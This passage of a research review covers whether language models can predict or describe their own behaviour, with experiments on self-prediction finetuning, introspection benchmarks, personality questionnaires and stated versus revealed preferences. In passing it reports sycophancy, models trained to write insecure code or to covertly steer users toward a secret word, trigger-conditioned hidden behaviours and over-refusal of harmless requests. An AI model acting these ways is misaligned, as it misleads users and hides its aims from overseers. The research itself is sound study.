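The researchers next tested whether a model's predictions would change along with its behavior. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behavior and finetuned it on 1,000 replies from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to ordinary prompts. The training data contained no hypothetical questions. The finetuning also changed GPT-4o's replies to prompts outside the training set.

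Suppose a model would continue a sequence of countries with Somalia, and further training changed that answer to China. The correct prediction for the answer's second letter would change from "o" to "h", even though no training example contained that prediction. A model that simulates its own answer would predict "h", while one that relies on stored facts about its old answers would still predict "o".

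Binder and colleagues found that on prompts where the reply had changed, the model's predictions matched its new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and its old behavior 21.7 percent of the time. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern, and GPT-3.5 a weaker one. These results are some of their best evidence for simulation, but the ability seems fragile, because models began to lose it when the researchers used more than 1,000 replies to change the behavior.

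Finetuning might also help by making a model's behavior more typical and so easier for anyone to predict. Blandfort and Pawar observed this effect on one test when they repeated this kind of training. Binder and colleagues corrected for it by resampling their test prompts so that the behavior was about equally varied before and after training, and the self-advantage remained.

They also checked whether a model could predict how likely its different answers were. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent. Since "cat" and "bat" both have "a" as their second letter, a perfect self-predictor would answer "a" with this probability:

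P("a") = P("cat") + P("bat") = 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7

To measure actual probabilities, the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, and sampled 20 replies to each of 1,000 prompts. On the second letters of animal names, the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual probabilities fell from 23.0 points before training to 8.7 after it. When another model with the same training predicted Llama's probabilities, the average gap was still 21.3 points.

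This is surprising because the training examples contained only the model's most likely answer to each prompt, with no information about how often it would say something else. Yet the trained models also gave fairly accurate probabilities for their second and third most likely answers. A model that simulated itself would have this information, because the computation that favors "cat" also gives some weight to "bear" and "bat". However, Llama showed no clear advantage in calibration when it predicted whether its choice would fit an ethical description or belong to a given set of options.

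### "Fuji", then "u"

Binder and colleagues illustrate their proposed mechanism with the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount". They ask what the second character of the model's continuation would be. The proposal has two steps:

1. The network processes the sentence much as it would if it had to continue it, and at some layer its activations come to represent "Fuji".
2. Later layers use that representation to work out the second letter, and the model outputs "u".

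The word "Fuji" never appears in the text. Both steps must happen in a single pass through the network's layers, so the first must finish early enough to leave layers for the second. Binder and colleagues suspect GPT-3.5 did poorly because it was not capable enough to chain the steps.

They offer this mechanism as speculation, and their experiments measure only the models' outputs. A network could also learn a direct association between the sentence and the letter "u" without first representing "Fuji". The behavior-change experiment makes a fixed association less likely, since the prediction changed when only the ordinary replies had changed. But to show that the network represents "Fuji" first, researchers would have to find that representation in the activations and show that changing it changes the letter.

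The account predicts where models should fail. Writing a story takes hundreds of forward passes, and a network can't do all of that in the single pass before it answers a hypothetical question. Binder and colleagues found that most models couldn't beat the dummy predictor when asked to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, the number of words in their reply or the sentiment of their movie review. GPT-4o failed even to predict the third word of its reply.

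These failures fit the account but are not strong evidence for it. Long replies are hard for anyone to predict, because a random choice early in a story can change the rest. The tested models are also far weaker than those available in late 2026, which may be able to do more in a single pass.

### When an outsider does just as well

Models also had no self-advantage in predicting their own sycophancy, which matters more in practice. A sycophantic model goes along with the user, for instance by abandoning an answer when the user asks, "Are you sure?" Binder and colleagues trained Llama 70B to predict when it would do this. It was right 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the dummy predictor. But GPT-4o, trained on the same examples, predicted Llama's behavior with 76.5 percent accuracy.

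Llama had evidently learned something true about itself, but GPT-4o could learn it too. It might have been a pattern such as "Llama gives in on hard science questions", which either model could have stored as a general fact. Self-simulation would have been much harder here than in the Mount Fuji example, because Llama would have had to work out its first answer, process the user's doubt and then work out a second answer without writing anything.

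The result shows that high accuracy after training doesn't require self-simulation. It also suggests that the self-advantage may be missing for some of the behavior developers most want to ask about. They don't need a model to predict details such as the second letter of its reply, because it is easier to run the model and check.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar result for two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Both learned to judge claims about how their behavior would change if a prompt were different, and training on each other's behavior worked as well as training on their own. However, the paper cites another 2026 study that found a self-advantage when models predicted the effect of hints.

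### Similar models

The linguists and cognitive scientists Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that Binder and colleagues didn't control for how similar the models were. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so Llama might predict its own behavior better than GPT-4o does because its guesses come from a Llama model. If so, a near-copy of Llama would predict Llama's behavior just as well, and Llama would have no access to itself that the copy lacked.

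Song and colleagues tested 21 open models without any finetuning. Some were almost identical, differing only in the random numbers that developers used to start their training. In the first experiment, they used pairs of sentences that differed slightly, with one grammatical and the other not. They measured a model's underlying preference from the probabilities it gave the two sentences:

Direct = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

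They also asked models questions such as which sentence was better English, and measured how strongly each model favored each answer. They correlated every model's answers with every model's underlying preferences. If models had special access to their own preferences, each model's answers should match its own preferences better than those of a near-copy.

They did not. A second experiment, in which models chose between two words to continue a text, gave the same result, even when the text was a random string of words and so there was no right answer. A model's answers matched the preferences of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched its own preferences no better than similarity would predict. In the grammar experiment, the correlation between a model's answers and its own preferences never exceeded 0.25.

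This is a stronger argument against privileged access than against self-simulation. A near-copy of Llama could predict Llama by simulating itself, as people can with like-minded friends. Suppose that model A's answers are just a noisy readout of its own preferences. Their correlation with model B's preferences would then be

r(answers A, preferences B) = r(answers A, preferences A) × r(preferences A, preferences B)

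The match gets steadily worse as B becomes less like A, with no jump when B is A itself. We would therefore expect no jump from simulation either. But Song and colleagues also found that, after accounting for similarity, models matched themselves slightly less well than expected. This suggests that the models' answers drew partly on general knowledge of English that they all share.

Song and colleagues also asked different questions from Binder and colleagues, and their models had no training in self-prediction. A question about which sentence is better English doesn't require a model to report which one it would be more likely to write. Training in self-prediction may create a new ability, as critics suspect, or may teach models to use information they already compute. Song and colleagues' results don't show which, but they do show that models don't reliably use such information when merely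 asked about language.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behavior helped other models predict that behavior better than explanations from a model of a different family, even a stronger one. Some of the models could draw on reasoning they had written earlier, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write such reasoning, also showed the advantage. A more closely related model might have explained the behavior equally well, however. An explanation could also come from an abstract self-model, without any simulation.

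### The cost of just running the model

In a later paper, *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue for a stricter standard. They say a system introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. They imagine someone who takes your temperature while you sleep and shows you the thermometer when you wake. You can then correctly say whether you have a fever, but so could anyone else who saw the thermometer.

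A similar experiment tested whether language models could identify their own temperature setting. Four models wrote a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting was. They were no more accurate than chance or than other models that read the same sentence. They were apparently judging the style of the text, which any reader can see.

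It's not clear that the experiments with hypothetical questions meet this standard. Anyone who can ask Llama 70B such a question can also give it the inner prompt directly and check the second letter of its reply. That takes about as much computation and is almost always right, while Llama's self-predictions were right less than half the time. The outsider in Binder and colleagues' experiments couldn't do this because it had only examples of Llama's behavior. Song, Lederman and colleagues still say those experiments provide some evidence of privileged access, so they may have had such an outsider in mind.

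Self-simulation could meet the stricter standard if it let a model predict a long reply in a single pass. For example, a correct one-word answer about a thousand-word story the model would write would save an outsider from having to generate the story. But the trained models failed to predict long replies.

### Does simulating oneself mean representing oneself?

Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation would use internal information that an outsider can't recover from the prompt. But they deny that it is introspection in a strong sense, because it doesn't require a model to represent its own states.

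They compare the missing ability to reflection, a feature of some programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also get descriptions of those values, such as their types, and act on the descriptions. Every language model uses its activations, but that doesn't mean it has descriptions of them. For example, a model that labels a movie review as positive gets the label from its internal representation of the review, but people don't call that introspection.

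The same reasoning applies to "Fuji". The later layers need only the word itself to find its second letter. They could do the same work if "Fuji" had appeared in the prompt, and they don't need to represent it as what the model would have said. Lindsey similarly requires that a model represent its own state, not just voice it. If researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", it may complete "I am thinking about" with that word without first representing itself as thinking about love. He therefore prefers questions that a model can't answer just by voicing the state, such as whether it notices an unexpected thought. Asking for a letter of "Fuji" also adds a step, but that step is spelling, so it doesn't show that the model has recognized anything about its own state.

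Singh and colleagues also worry that finetuning may create a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general capacity. They show that on some other supposedly introspective tasks, a classifier given only the input does as well as the model.

Their argument is convincing, but it doesn't make self-simulation any less useful for prediction. A model can answer the question about the second letter correctly whether or not it represents "Fuji" as its own. But success on such questions shouldn't be treated as evidence that a model can report on its other internal states, such as its goals. Those reports might need a different mechanism.

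### Self-prediction without special training

Naphade and colleagues tested whether models predict themselves better than outsiders do even without training. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks:

- **Word prediction:** name a particular word, such as the second, of the reply it would give to a prompt.
- **Ethical dilemmas:** predict which of two actions it would favor after reasoning step by step.
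- **Prompt reconstruction:** read a reply it wrote earlier and pick the question that produced it from several paraphrases.
- **Heads-Up:** write clues to a secret word for a fresh copy of itself to guess.

Across these tasks, models predicted their own behavior better on average than other models did (p = 0.021). Nobody had finetuned them to predict themselves, so such training can't explain the advantage. But the comparison doesn't adjust for similarity between models, and the tasks require different abilities.

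Self-simulation is most plausible for word prediction, at least for the first word or two, because the network would compute those words almost immediately if it answered the question directly. Scores ranged from 38 to 60 percent. Some of this success could come from general associations, since many replies start with words like "The", but other models could use those associations too.

The other two tasks that don't require predicting a reply are weaker evidence. In prompt reconstruction, the prompt contains the reply and the possible questions, so a model can compare them by rereading. In Heads-Up, a copy of the model may understand the clues because it has learned the same word associations. Nearly every model also scored above 90 percent on Heads-Up, which leaves little room to detect an advantage.

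The dilemmas produced the most striking result. Naphade and colleagues generated 750 dilemmas and kept the 196 on which three other models disagreed most. A model answered each dilemma in three ways. It reasoned at length and then gave probabilities for the two actions, it gave probabilities immediately, or it predicted, without reasoning, the probabilities it would give after reasoning. The researchers compared the results with a standard measure of how far a distribution q is from a distribution p:

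KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

When OpenAI's GPT 5.2 predicted the answers it would give after reasoning, its predictions were much closer to those answers than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has latent access to its long-term behavior. If they are right, the two-step account can't easily explain that access, because the model would have to simulate a long chain of thought in one pass.

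A simpler explanation is that asking for a prediction makes the model more cautious. Suppose that after reasoning, the model assigns probabilities of 70 and 30 percent to two actions. An immediate answer of 99 and 1 percent scores about 0.78 on this measure, where lower is better. An answer of 50 and 50 percent scores about 0.08, although it doesn't indicate which action the model will favor. A model that merely hedged when asked to predict its reasoned answer could therefore appear to foresee it. The model might also know that careful reasoners see both sides of a dilemma, which would be a generic model of reasoners rather than a simulation of its own reasoning. One could check whether another model, given the same request, predicts GPT 5.2's reasoned answers equally well.

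### What changed inside, and what training taught

Naphade and colleagues looked for a mechanism in a smaller model, Qwen3-32B. They studied attention, which sets how much each position in the text draws on earlier positions. When the model predicted its reasoned choice, its answer began to diverge from its immediate answer at layer 60, where attention was spread over more of the prompt. Replacing the attention pattern from the immediate answer with the one from the prediction accounted for 23.9 percent of the difference between the answers.

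They call the effect "attention diffusion" and suggest that it leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma, as written reasoning would. On that reading, the model gets closer to its reasoned answer by attending to the prompt more evenly, rather than by simulating its future chain of thought. Even this may overstate what the model does, since the instructions for making a prediction are longer than those for an immediate answer, and a longer prompt gives attention more tokens to spread across. More than three quarters of the difference also remains unexplained.

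Their finetuning experiment is easier to interpret. They trained Qwen3-8B on 500 questions to use words from a set of 50 random labels as the first or second word of its replies. They then asked the model what its first or second word would probably be. Its predictions improved, even though it had never seen such prediction questions in training.

Naphade and colleagues explain this by learned association. Training links the text of a question to a label, and a prompt asking about the first word still contains that text. The model can produce the label by responding to the familiar question and ignoring the rest of the prompt. This also shows how a change in behavior can carry over to self-prediction, as it did with GPT-4o, even if the model doesn't know about the change. But GPT-4o had to report a property of its new reply, such as the second letter, while Qwen only had to repeat the label.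 The experiment therefore supports the first step of the "Fuji" account but doesn't test the second.

### Avoiding an answer one can't see

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests models with a game in which they must predict their own answer and use the prediction without stating it. In the Second Chance Game, a model sees a question it has answered before, but its earlier answer is hidden. The prompt says that the answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and asks for a different one. To be sure of changing its answer, the model has to work out what it would have said.

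Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version, in which the prompt says only that the response was "lost in transmission" and asks the model to choose again. He then calculated

score = (change rate in the game − neutral change rate) / (1 − neutral change rate)

If a model changes 30 percent of its answers in the neutral version and 65 percent in the game, it scores 0.5. A model that always avoided its old answer would score 1.

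Many models scored above zero, but they could have done so without self-prediction. Ackerman tested three alternative explanations on models that report their token probabilities. If a model guessed at random, it should do no better than chance on questions it had originally got wrong. If it chose implausible answers, it should not favor the option it had originally ranked second. If it just added noise to its decision, its probabilities should become more spread out. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed all three tests on both multiple-choice question sets, one on science and one on general facts.

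Self-simulation would explain the models' success, since a model that silently reached its usual answer could reject it and choose the next best. But the game doesn't compare the models with an outside predictor. A model told that its answer was wrong might assume it had chosen the most tempting option, which another model could often guess. Training on conversations in which users correct a chatbot could teach a model to make this assumption.

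The models also changed their answers at most half as often as they should have. Random guessing among four options would have produced a change 75 percent of the time, well above the rate for any of the models. They were more likely to change an answer when they had been less certain of it at first. This is odd if they could identify the answer to avoid, since someone who is sure she answered "B" should find it easy to pick something else.

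A weaker mechanism could produce this pattern. Suppose the word "incorrect" slightly lowers the probability of whichever option is ahead. If the model originally gave two options 40 and 35 percent, a small reduction is enough to change the answer, but if it gave one option 95 percent, that option stays ahead. The network would still have to compute its usual answer, which is the first step of a self-simulation, but it would not need to identify that answer as the one it had given before.

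## How language models come to describe their own tendencies

A language model may be able to work out its next answer and still be unable to say what it usually does. Answering "Do you take risks?" requires predicting a tendency, and silently working out one answer covers only one case. People can answer from summaries of their traits, built up by observing themselves. A language model usually can't build such summaries this way, because it starts each conversation with no memory of the others. Yet models can name some tendencies that they learned only from examples.

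### Learning to gamble, then saying so

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues finetuned models on economic choices, such as choosing between a guaranteed reward and a 50 percent chance of a larger one. The training examples showed which option to pick but never described the general tendency behind the choices. When asked about themselves in new conversations, models that had learned to gamble tended to describe themselves as risk-seeking, and those that had learned to play safe as risk-averse.

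The new conversations didn't contain any of the models' earlier choices, so the models couldn't have inferred this from them. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) add in *Self-Interpretability* that the models can't have been repeating a description they had read, since the habit came only from examples of behavior. The two kinds of training led to opposite descriptions, so finetuning doesn't simply make models call themselves bold.

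Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, used open models to repeat the experiment and two others from Betley's study. In one of the two, models learned to write code with security holes. In the other, they learned a game in which they had to get the user to say a secret word without saying it themselves or revealing their aim. The researchers then asked the models questions such as whether their code was secure, or which of ten words they were trying to get the user to say.

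The answers showed awareness of the trained habit 100 percent of the time for risk, 85 percent for insecure code, 66 percent for the secret word "ring", and 56 percent for the secret word "spring". The paper's tables give no scores for untrained models, but the rate was at most 22 percent when a model's activations were altered using a direction learned from the wrong task.

The perfect score for risk is limited evidence that the model can describe its own habit. "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" is itself a choice between risk and safety, so a model with a habit of choosing risk can answer correctly by following the habit. Another question is a better test because the model has to describe the habit. The model was told that it had been finetuned to choose between lotteries in a particular way and was asked which way that was.

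### What finetuning might leave behind

A model could produce these descriptions in at least three ways. Finetuning might store a fact such as "I take risks" alongside the habit, adding to the model's abstract self-model. The model might instead derive the description from whatever now makes it choose gambles, without a separate stored fact. Or it might simulate a sample choice without writing it out, find that it favors the gamble, and answer "risk".

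Researchers could test whether a model relies on a stored fact about its habit by changing the habit again. The stored fact could then be out of date, as some of Llama-3.3-70B's self-descriptions were in Blandfort and Pawar's experiment, while a readout or a simulation should change with the habit.

Researchers could test whether a model's self-description is a readout or a simulation by varying the examples mentioned before the question. Suppose a model gambles with money but is careful with people's health. If it simulates a sample choice, its answer to "How much risk do you take?" should depend heavily on whether the conversation has just mentioned lotteries or surgery. Simulation should also work badly for habits that take many steps. A model would have to simulate a whole conversation to find its secret word this way, and the models in Binder and colleagues' experiments couldn't predict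 even basic features of long replies. The lower scores on the word game are consistent with this, but a model that relied only on full simulations should have scored even lower.

Bozoukov and colleagues left the original weights unchanged and trained a small addition to one layer, which could only push that layer's output along a single direction, by an amount that depended on the input. For risk and insecure code, this worked about as well as training larger additions to every layer. Training such a limited addition is unlikely to have stored the habit in one place and a description of it in another. Steering vectors can produce the same self-descriptions, which also suggests that the habit and its description have a common source.

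*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) found that finetuning on risky choices has about the same effect as adding a constant steering vector. A constant push toward risk would affect both what a model chooses and how it describes itself. According to *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), the effect on self-description weakens when the habit appears only after a trigger, such as a particular phrase in the prompt. This is evidence that the model describes its habit by detecting the push rather than by recalling a stored fact. A model that had stored "I take risks when I see that phrase" could report it at any time, but a model that relies on detecting the push can't do so when the phrase is absent.

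But a push toward risk might make the word "risk" more likely in any context, not just when the model describes itself. One could check by asking the model how much risk its user or a typical accountant takes. If the model now describes everyone as a risk-taker, its description of itself is accurate only by accident.

### Random tastes for Macbeth

Plunkett and colleagues wanted to know whether models could report something more precise than "I take risks". They invented 100 agents, each with its own kind of decision, such as Macbeth choosing between condos. The options differed on five attributes, and each agent gave every attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. The agent chose the option with the higher score:

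score = ω₁x₁ + ω₂x₂ + ω₃x₃ + ω₄x₄ + ω₅x₅

Here ω is an attribute's weight and x is the option's normalized value on that attribute. Suppose Macbeth gives natural light a weight of 80 and ceiling height a weight of −60, and the other three attributes are ignored. A condo with values of 0.9 for light and 0.8 for ceiling height scores 72 − 48 = 24. One with values of 0.5 and 0.1 scores 40 − 6 = 34, so Macbeth chooses the darker condo with the lower ceiling.

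The researchers finetuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each agent. The examples never mentioned the weights. The researchers then had the models make new choices for each agent, and used those choices to estimate the weights the models were actually using. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, so the training had worked.

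In separate conversations, the models considered further decisions but reported only how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The correlation between their reports and the weights they were using was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. To check whether common sense could explain these correlations, Plunkett and colleagues asked the original models, which had not learned the agents' tastes, the same questions. Their correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01.

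Plunkett and colleagues then finetuned the models on the correct weights for half the agents and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the best result they cite for people, about 0.80. The training also raised the correlations for 100 new agents, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The models had not been trained on these agents' preferences, so their choices of, say, a cereal for Jean Valjean depended on preferences they already had. General knowledge could explain more of this second improvement, because those preferences probably resemble ordinary human ones. Practice at turning such preferences into numbers might have been enough to raise the correlations.

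The reports on random weights are hard to explain by a quick simulation. One simulated choice shows only which of two condos the model would pick, and the model would need many such choices to estimate five weights. The reports seem more likely to come from a stored fact or a readout. Plunkett and colleagues suggest that learning the weights may also have taught the models to report them, as a side effect, without looking inward. Singh and colleagues likewise note that the reports may reflect stored self-knowledge rather than a model monitoring its decision as it happens.

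The weights that a model learned differed somewhat from the ones it was supposed to learn. This difference could help show whether the model's reports are a readout of its weights or an inference from its training examples. A readout should match the weights in use, including the model's mistakes, while an inference might be closer to the intended weights. Plunkett and colleagues compared the reports with the weights in use, but the two sets of weights are so similar that a correlation with one is weak evidence that the reports follow it rather than the other.

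The training examples asked the model to imagine being Macbeth, and its reports were about his tastes. It may have learned them much as a reader learns about a character in a novel, and another model trained on the same choices might report Macbeth's weights equally well. The experiment shows that a model can describe a pattern it has learned only from examples, but without a cross-prediction test it doesn't establish privileged access.

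### Personality questionnaires

People mostly want to know about habits that nobody deliberately trained into a model. Researchers have often tried to study these by giving models personality questionnaires written for people. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared 12 models' answers with their behavior. The questionnaires covered self-regulation and the "Big Five" traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The behavioral tests measured risk-taking, stereotyping, sycophancy and two forms of honesty. In the sycophancy test, a model judged a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's contrary opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its judgment to match.

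Only about 24 percent of the associations between traits and behavior were statistically significant. Of these, 52 percent went in the direction that studies of people would suggest, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better, and Qwen3-235B reached 82 percent across all its associations. Yet the training that turns a raw network into an assistant had made the questionnaire answers themselves more stable and more like a coherent human personality.

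Han and colleagues also told models to adopt an agreeable persona. Self-reported agreeableness then clearly distinguished these models from models without the persona (regression coefficient 3.95), but sycophancy did not (0.03). A prompt can thus change how a model describes itself without much changing how it behaves.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. Han and colleagues analyzed each model separately, so the variation came from changes in the system prompt, temperature and random seed. A model that correctly gave itself the same score every time would show no correlation. The human benchmark is also questionable, because a model could know itself well even if its traits led to different behavior than the same traits would in a person.

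*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) avoids both problems by comparing models with each other on traits suited to language models. Its questionnaire asked about habits such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Each of the 25 models answered all 300 questions 30 times, and the answers grouped into five traits. The models also wrote 2,500 replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them.

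The average correlation between self-described and rated traits was only 0.09. Raters could easily tell that some models were more guarded than others, but the models' self-descriptions correlated with those ratings at −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly above average. Wordiness was a partial exception, at 0.40, although models that described themselves as wordy didn't write noticeably more words. With 25 models these estimates are imprecise, but they make a strong average link unlikely.

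The results also depended on the format of the questions. Some asked how the model tended to behave, while others described a situation and offered four responses. The models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, even when the questions were about the same kind of behavior.

Questions about a specific task may predict a model's behavior better. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced general statements such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious" with task-specific ones, such as intending to flip cards carefully in a card game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the models' answers predicted their behavior about as well as people's stated intentions predict theirs. The average correlation was 0.40 across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, compared with only 0.06 or 0.07 for the most predictive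 Big Five trait on these tasks.

In that setup, however, the model's answers about itself were still in its context during the task, so an earlier promise to act carefully may have caused the careful behavior. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the questions and the task in separate conversations, the link disappeared for sycophancy but survived for stereotyping and, to some extent, honesty. They suggest that self-reports are useful when training has fixed the behavior, but much less useful when the immediate prompt determines it. When the questions and the stereotyping task shared a conversation, though, models that reported intending to avoid bias showed more of it.

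### Stated and revealed preferences

A model can also say what it prefers, and researchers can compare this stated preference with a revealed one, which they infer from its choices. Predicting behavior from a stated preference requires a rule connecting the two, like the rule h that turns a fact about oneself into a prediction. This rule could be wrong even if the model is right about what it prefers.

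Language models' stated preferences can predict their behavior well. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models which entity they preferred in every pairing of 72. In separate conversations, a simulated user asked which of two entities to donate to. The rankings from the two tasks correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. Models also refused more often to give advice when it involved entities they liked less.

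Stated preferences did predict behavior here, but the two questions were very similar. A model that says it prefers one charity and then recommends it has barely had to apply the preference to a new kind of situation. The link was weaker when Slama and colleagues told models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for one of the entities. Two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, one was less accurate for them, and two showed no clear effect. On tasks that required tools and many steps, preferences made no detectable difference.

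In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models do better work for outcomes they say they want. They had seven models choose between outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, and used these choices to rank the outcomes for each model. The rankings predicted the models' other choices with 94 percent accuracy. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, the sponsor would fund either a highly ranked or a low-ranked outcome.

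Judges who didn't know which outcome had been promised preferred the entry written for the outcome the models ranked highly 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8 percent of comparisons, and the models wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful. The comparisons could therefore show changes in quality, but the models' own preferences didn't produce any.

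Effort may still follow preferences when it takes the form of persistence. In an experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), models had to send money to a recipient using a tool that always returned an error. They tended to make more attempts before giving up when they had said they would like the donation more, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Preferences predict advice, refusals and repeated attempts but not essay quality, perhaps because only the first three involve a decision about the preferred thing itself.

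*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers on standard tests of preference with their choices in strategic games. Models appeared to care more about their partner's payoff and the environment on the tests than in the games. Similarly, the Cornell students expected to give more to charity than they did.

The measured gap between the values models state and the values they act on also depends on whether they have to choose. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with the values they acted on in moral dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose in both cases, its two rankings correlated at about 0.2. When it could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions, the correlation rose to about 0.7, apparently because the forced answers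 had included many preferences that the model barely held. But when models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and the correlations fell to around zero or below.

Mahajan and colleagues then put each model's stated ranking into its prompt before the dilemmas. This rarely brought the model's choices closer to the ranking, and made Claude models' choices less consistent with it. Even a match between stated and revealed preferences would not by itself show self-knowledge. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that 20 models had similar preferences among tasks they actually had to perform, so a description of AI assistants in general would often have fit each of them.

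### The Quine Test

If a model accurately describes how it makes choices, another model should be able to follow the description and make the same choices. Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) tried this with ten models in *The Quine Test*. A quine is a computer program that prints its own code, and the test checks whether a model's description of itself can similarly reproduce the model's behavior.

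The researchers first asked each model 110 questions that required a choice, using a generic prompt. For example, the model had to choose between "a memorable rounded figure" and the exact but awkward one for a headline, and between helping a nation's own poor first and sending aid wherever the need was greatest. In a separate conversation, the model wrote a description of itself. The researchers gave this description to a different model, the receiver, as its system prompt and asked it the same 110 questions.

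They measured how closely the receiver's choices matched the author's with a fidelity score. For each question, let p and q be the two models' probabilities of choosing each option. The score is

F = 1 − average JSD(p, q)

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Identical probabilities give a score of 1, and certain but opposite choices give 0. If the author always picks the rounded figure and the receiver picks it half the time, the score for that question is about 0.69.

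A model compared with a fresh run of itself scored 0.979 on average. Different models already scored about 0.89 against each other without any description, so a description had to improve on that:

gain = F with the description − F without it

In one case, a description written by DeepSeek-V3 made the receiver, GLM-4.5-Air, less like DeepSeek. Their fidelity fell by 0.055, from 0.886 under the generic prompt to 0.831 after GLM read the description.

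On average, placing self-descriptions in the system prompt produced no gain. For every type of self-description, the upper bound of the confidence interval was below +0.01. Descriptions of 2,000 words did no better than ones of 100. It didn't help to tell the models writing the descriptions that another system would use them, or to tell the models receiving them to answer exactly as the described entity would. The researchers also had another model rewrite the descriptions over five rounds, guided by the receiving model's errors on a separate set of questions. In five of six pairs, no rewrite beat the original on that set.

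The descriptions changed the receivers' choices, but mostly in directions unrelated to the author's. In 15 of 20 pairs, the receiver ended up further from the author. Reading its own description also made a model less consistent with its usual choices, lowering its score from 0.979 to 0.918, while a text about ocean currents lowered the score only to 0.954.

To check that a prompt could make one model choose like another, the researchers gave receivers the author's actual answers to the 110 questions. Fidelity rose to between 0.955 and 0.960, so receivers could reproduce the author's choices when the prompt listed them.

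Receivers could also follow a general description. Babu and colleagues wrote three short policies, including a cautious "guardian" and a risk-taking "pioneer", and had models answer the questions under each one. When another model read the policy, its fidelity to the first model's choices rose by 0.198. The researchers then asked models following a policy to describe themselves, and gave receivers only those descriptions, which raised fidelity by almost as much, 0.185. On the same questions, fidelity fell by 0.010 when receivers read the models' ordinary self-descriptions.

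So models can write a description that another model can use, at least when their preferences come from a written policy in front of them, though they may have mostly restated that policy. The assigned personas also left more room for improvement, because they differed more from the receiving models' usual choices than the describing models' ordinary preferences did.

The researchers also tested whether a model describes itself better than another model does from the same evidence. They gave a model a list of its own choices, without saying whose they were, and asked it to describe the system that had made them. Another model received the same list and request. The original model then followed each description, scoring 0.781 with its own and 0.771 with the other model's, a difference that could easily be chance.

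### Why a true description can fail to transfer

Babu and colleagues point out that a failed transfer doesn't show that the models described themselves falsely. Accurate information about a model isn't necessarily enough to reproduce what it does elsewhere. In one control, they gave receivers between 50 and 57 of an author's real choices and tested them on different questions. Although the choices were real, the average gain was −0.008, with an interval from −0.041 to +0.024.

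A model's description of itself can be true but too general to predict a particular choice. Suppose a model writes that it values accuracy and clarity. Accuracy favors the exact figure in the headline and clarity favors the rounded one, so the description doesn't show which the model would choose. The model's own policy determines that, but the description leaves it out. Another model reading the description has to use its own policy instead, and two models can apply the same fact differently. In the earlier notation, the reader gets T from the description but has to use its own h.

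Some true statements also give the receiver no new information. If every model in the test tries to be helpful and honest, reading that the author does too can't bring a receiver closer to it. The descriptions did contain a little information about their particular authors. A receiver ended up 0.006 closer to an author after reading that author's description than after reading a third model's.

A self-description in a prompt works as an instruction as well as a source of information. Gemma 4 31B wrote descriptions saying that a system like it should claim to have no preferences, and when its prompt included them, it often declined to choose. Following such a description changes the behavior that the test measures.

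The test therefore measures whether a description is sufficient to reproduce a model's choices, which is a stricter requirement than truth. A more direct test of truth would finetune a known habit into the author, as Betley and colleagues did, and check whether its description includes the habit and whether a receiver then adopts it. If the description included the habit but the receiver didn't adopt it, the failure would be in the transfer, not in the author's self-description.

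## Why predicting one answer and describing a tendency come apart

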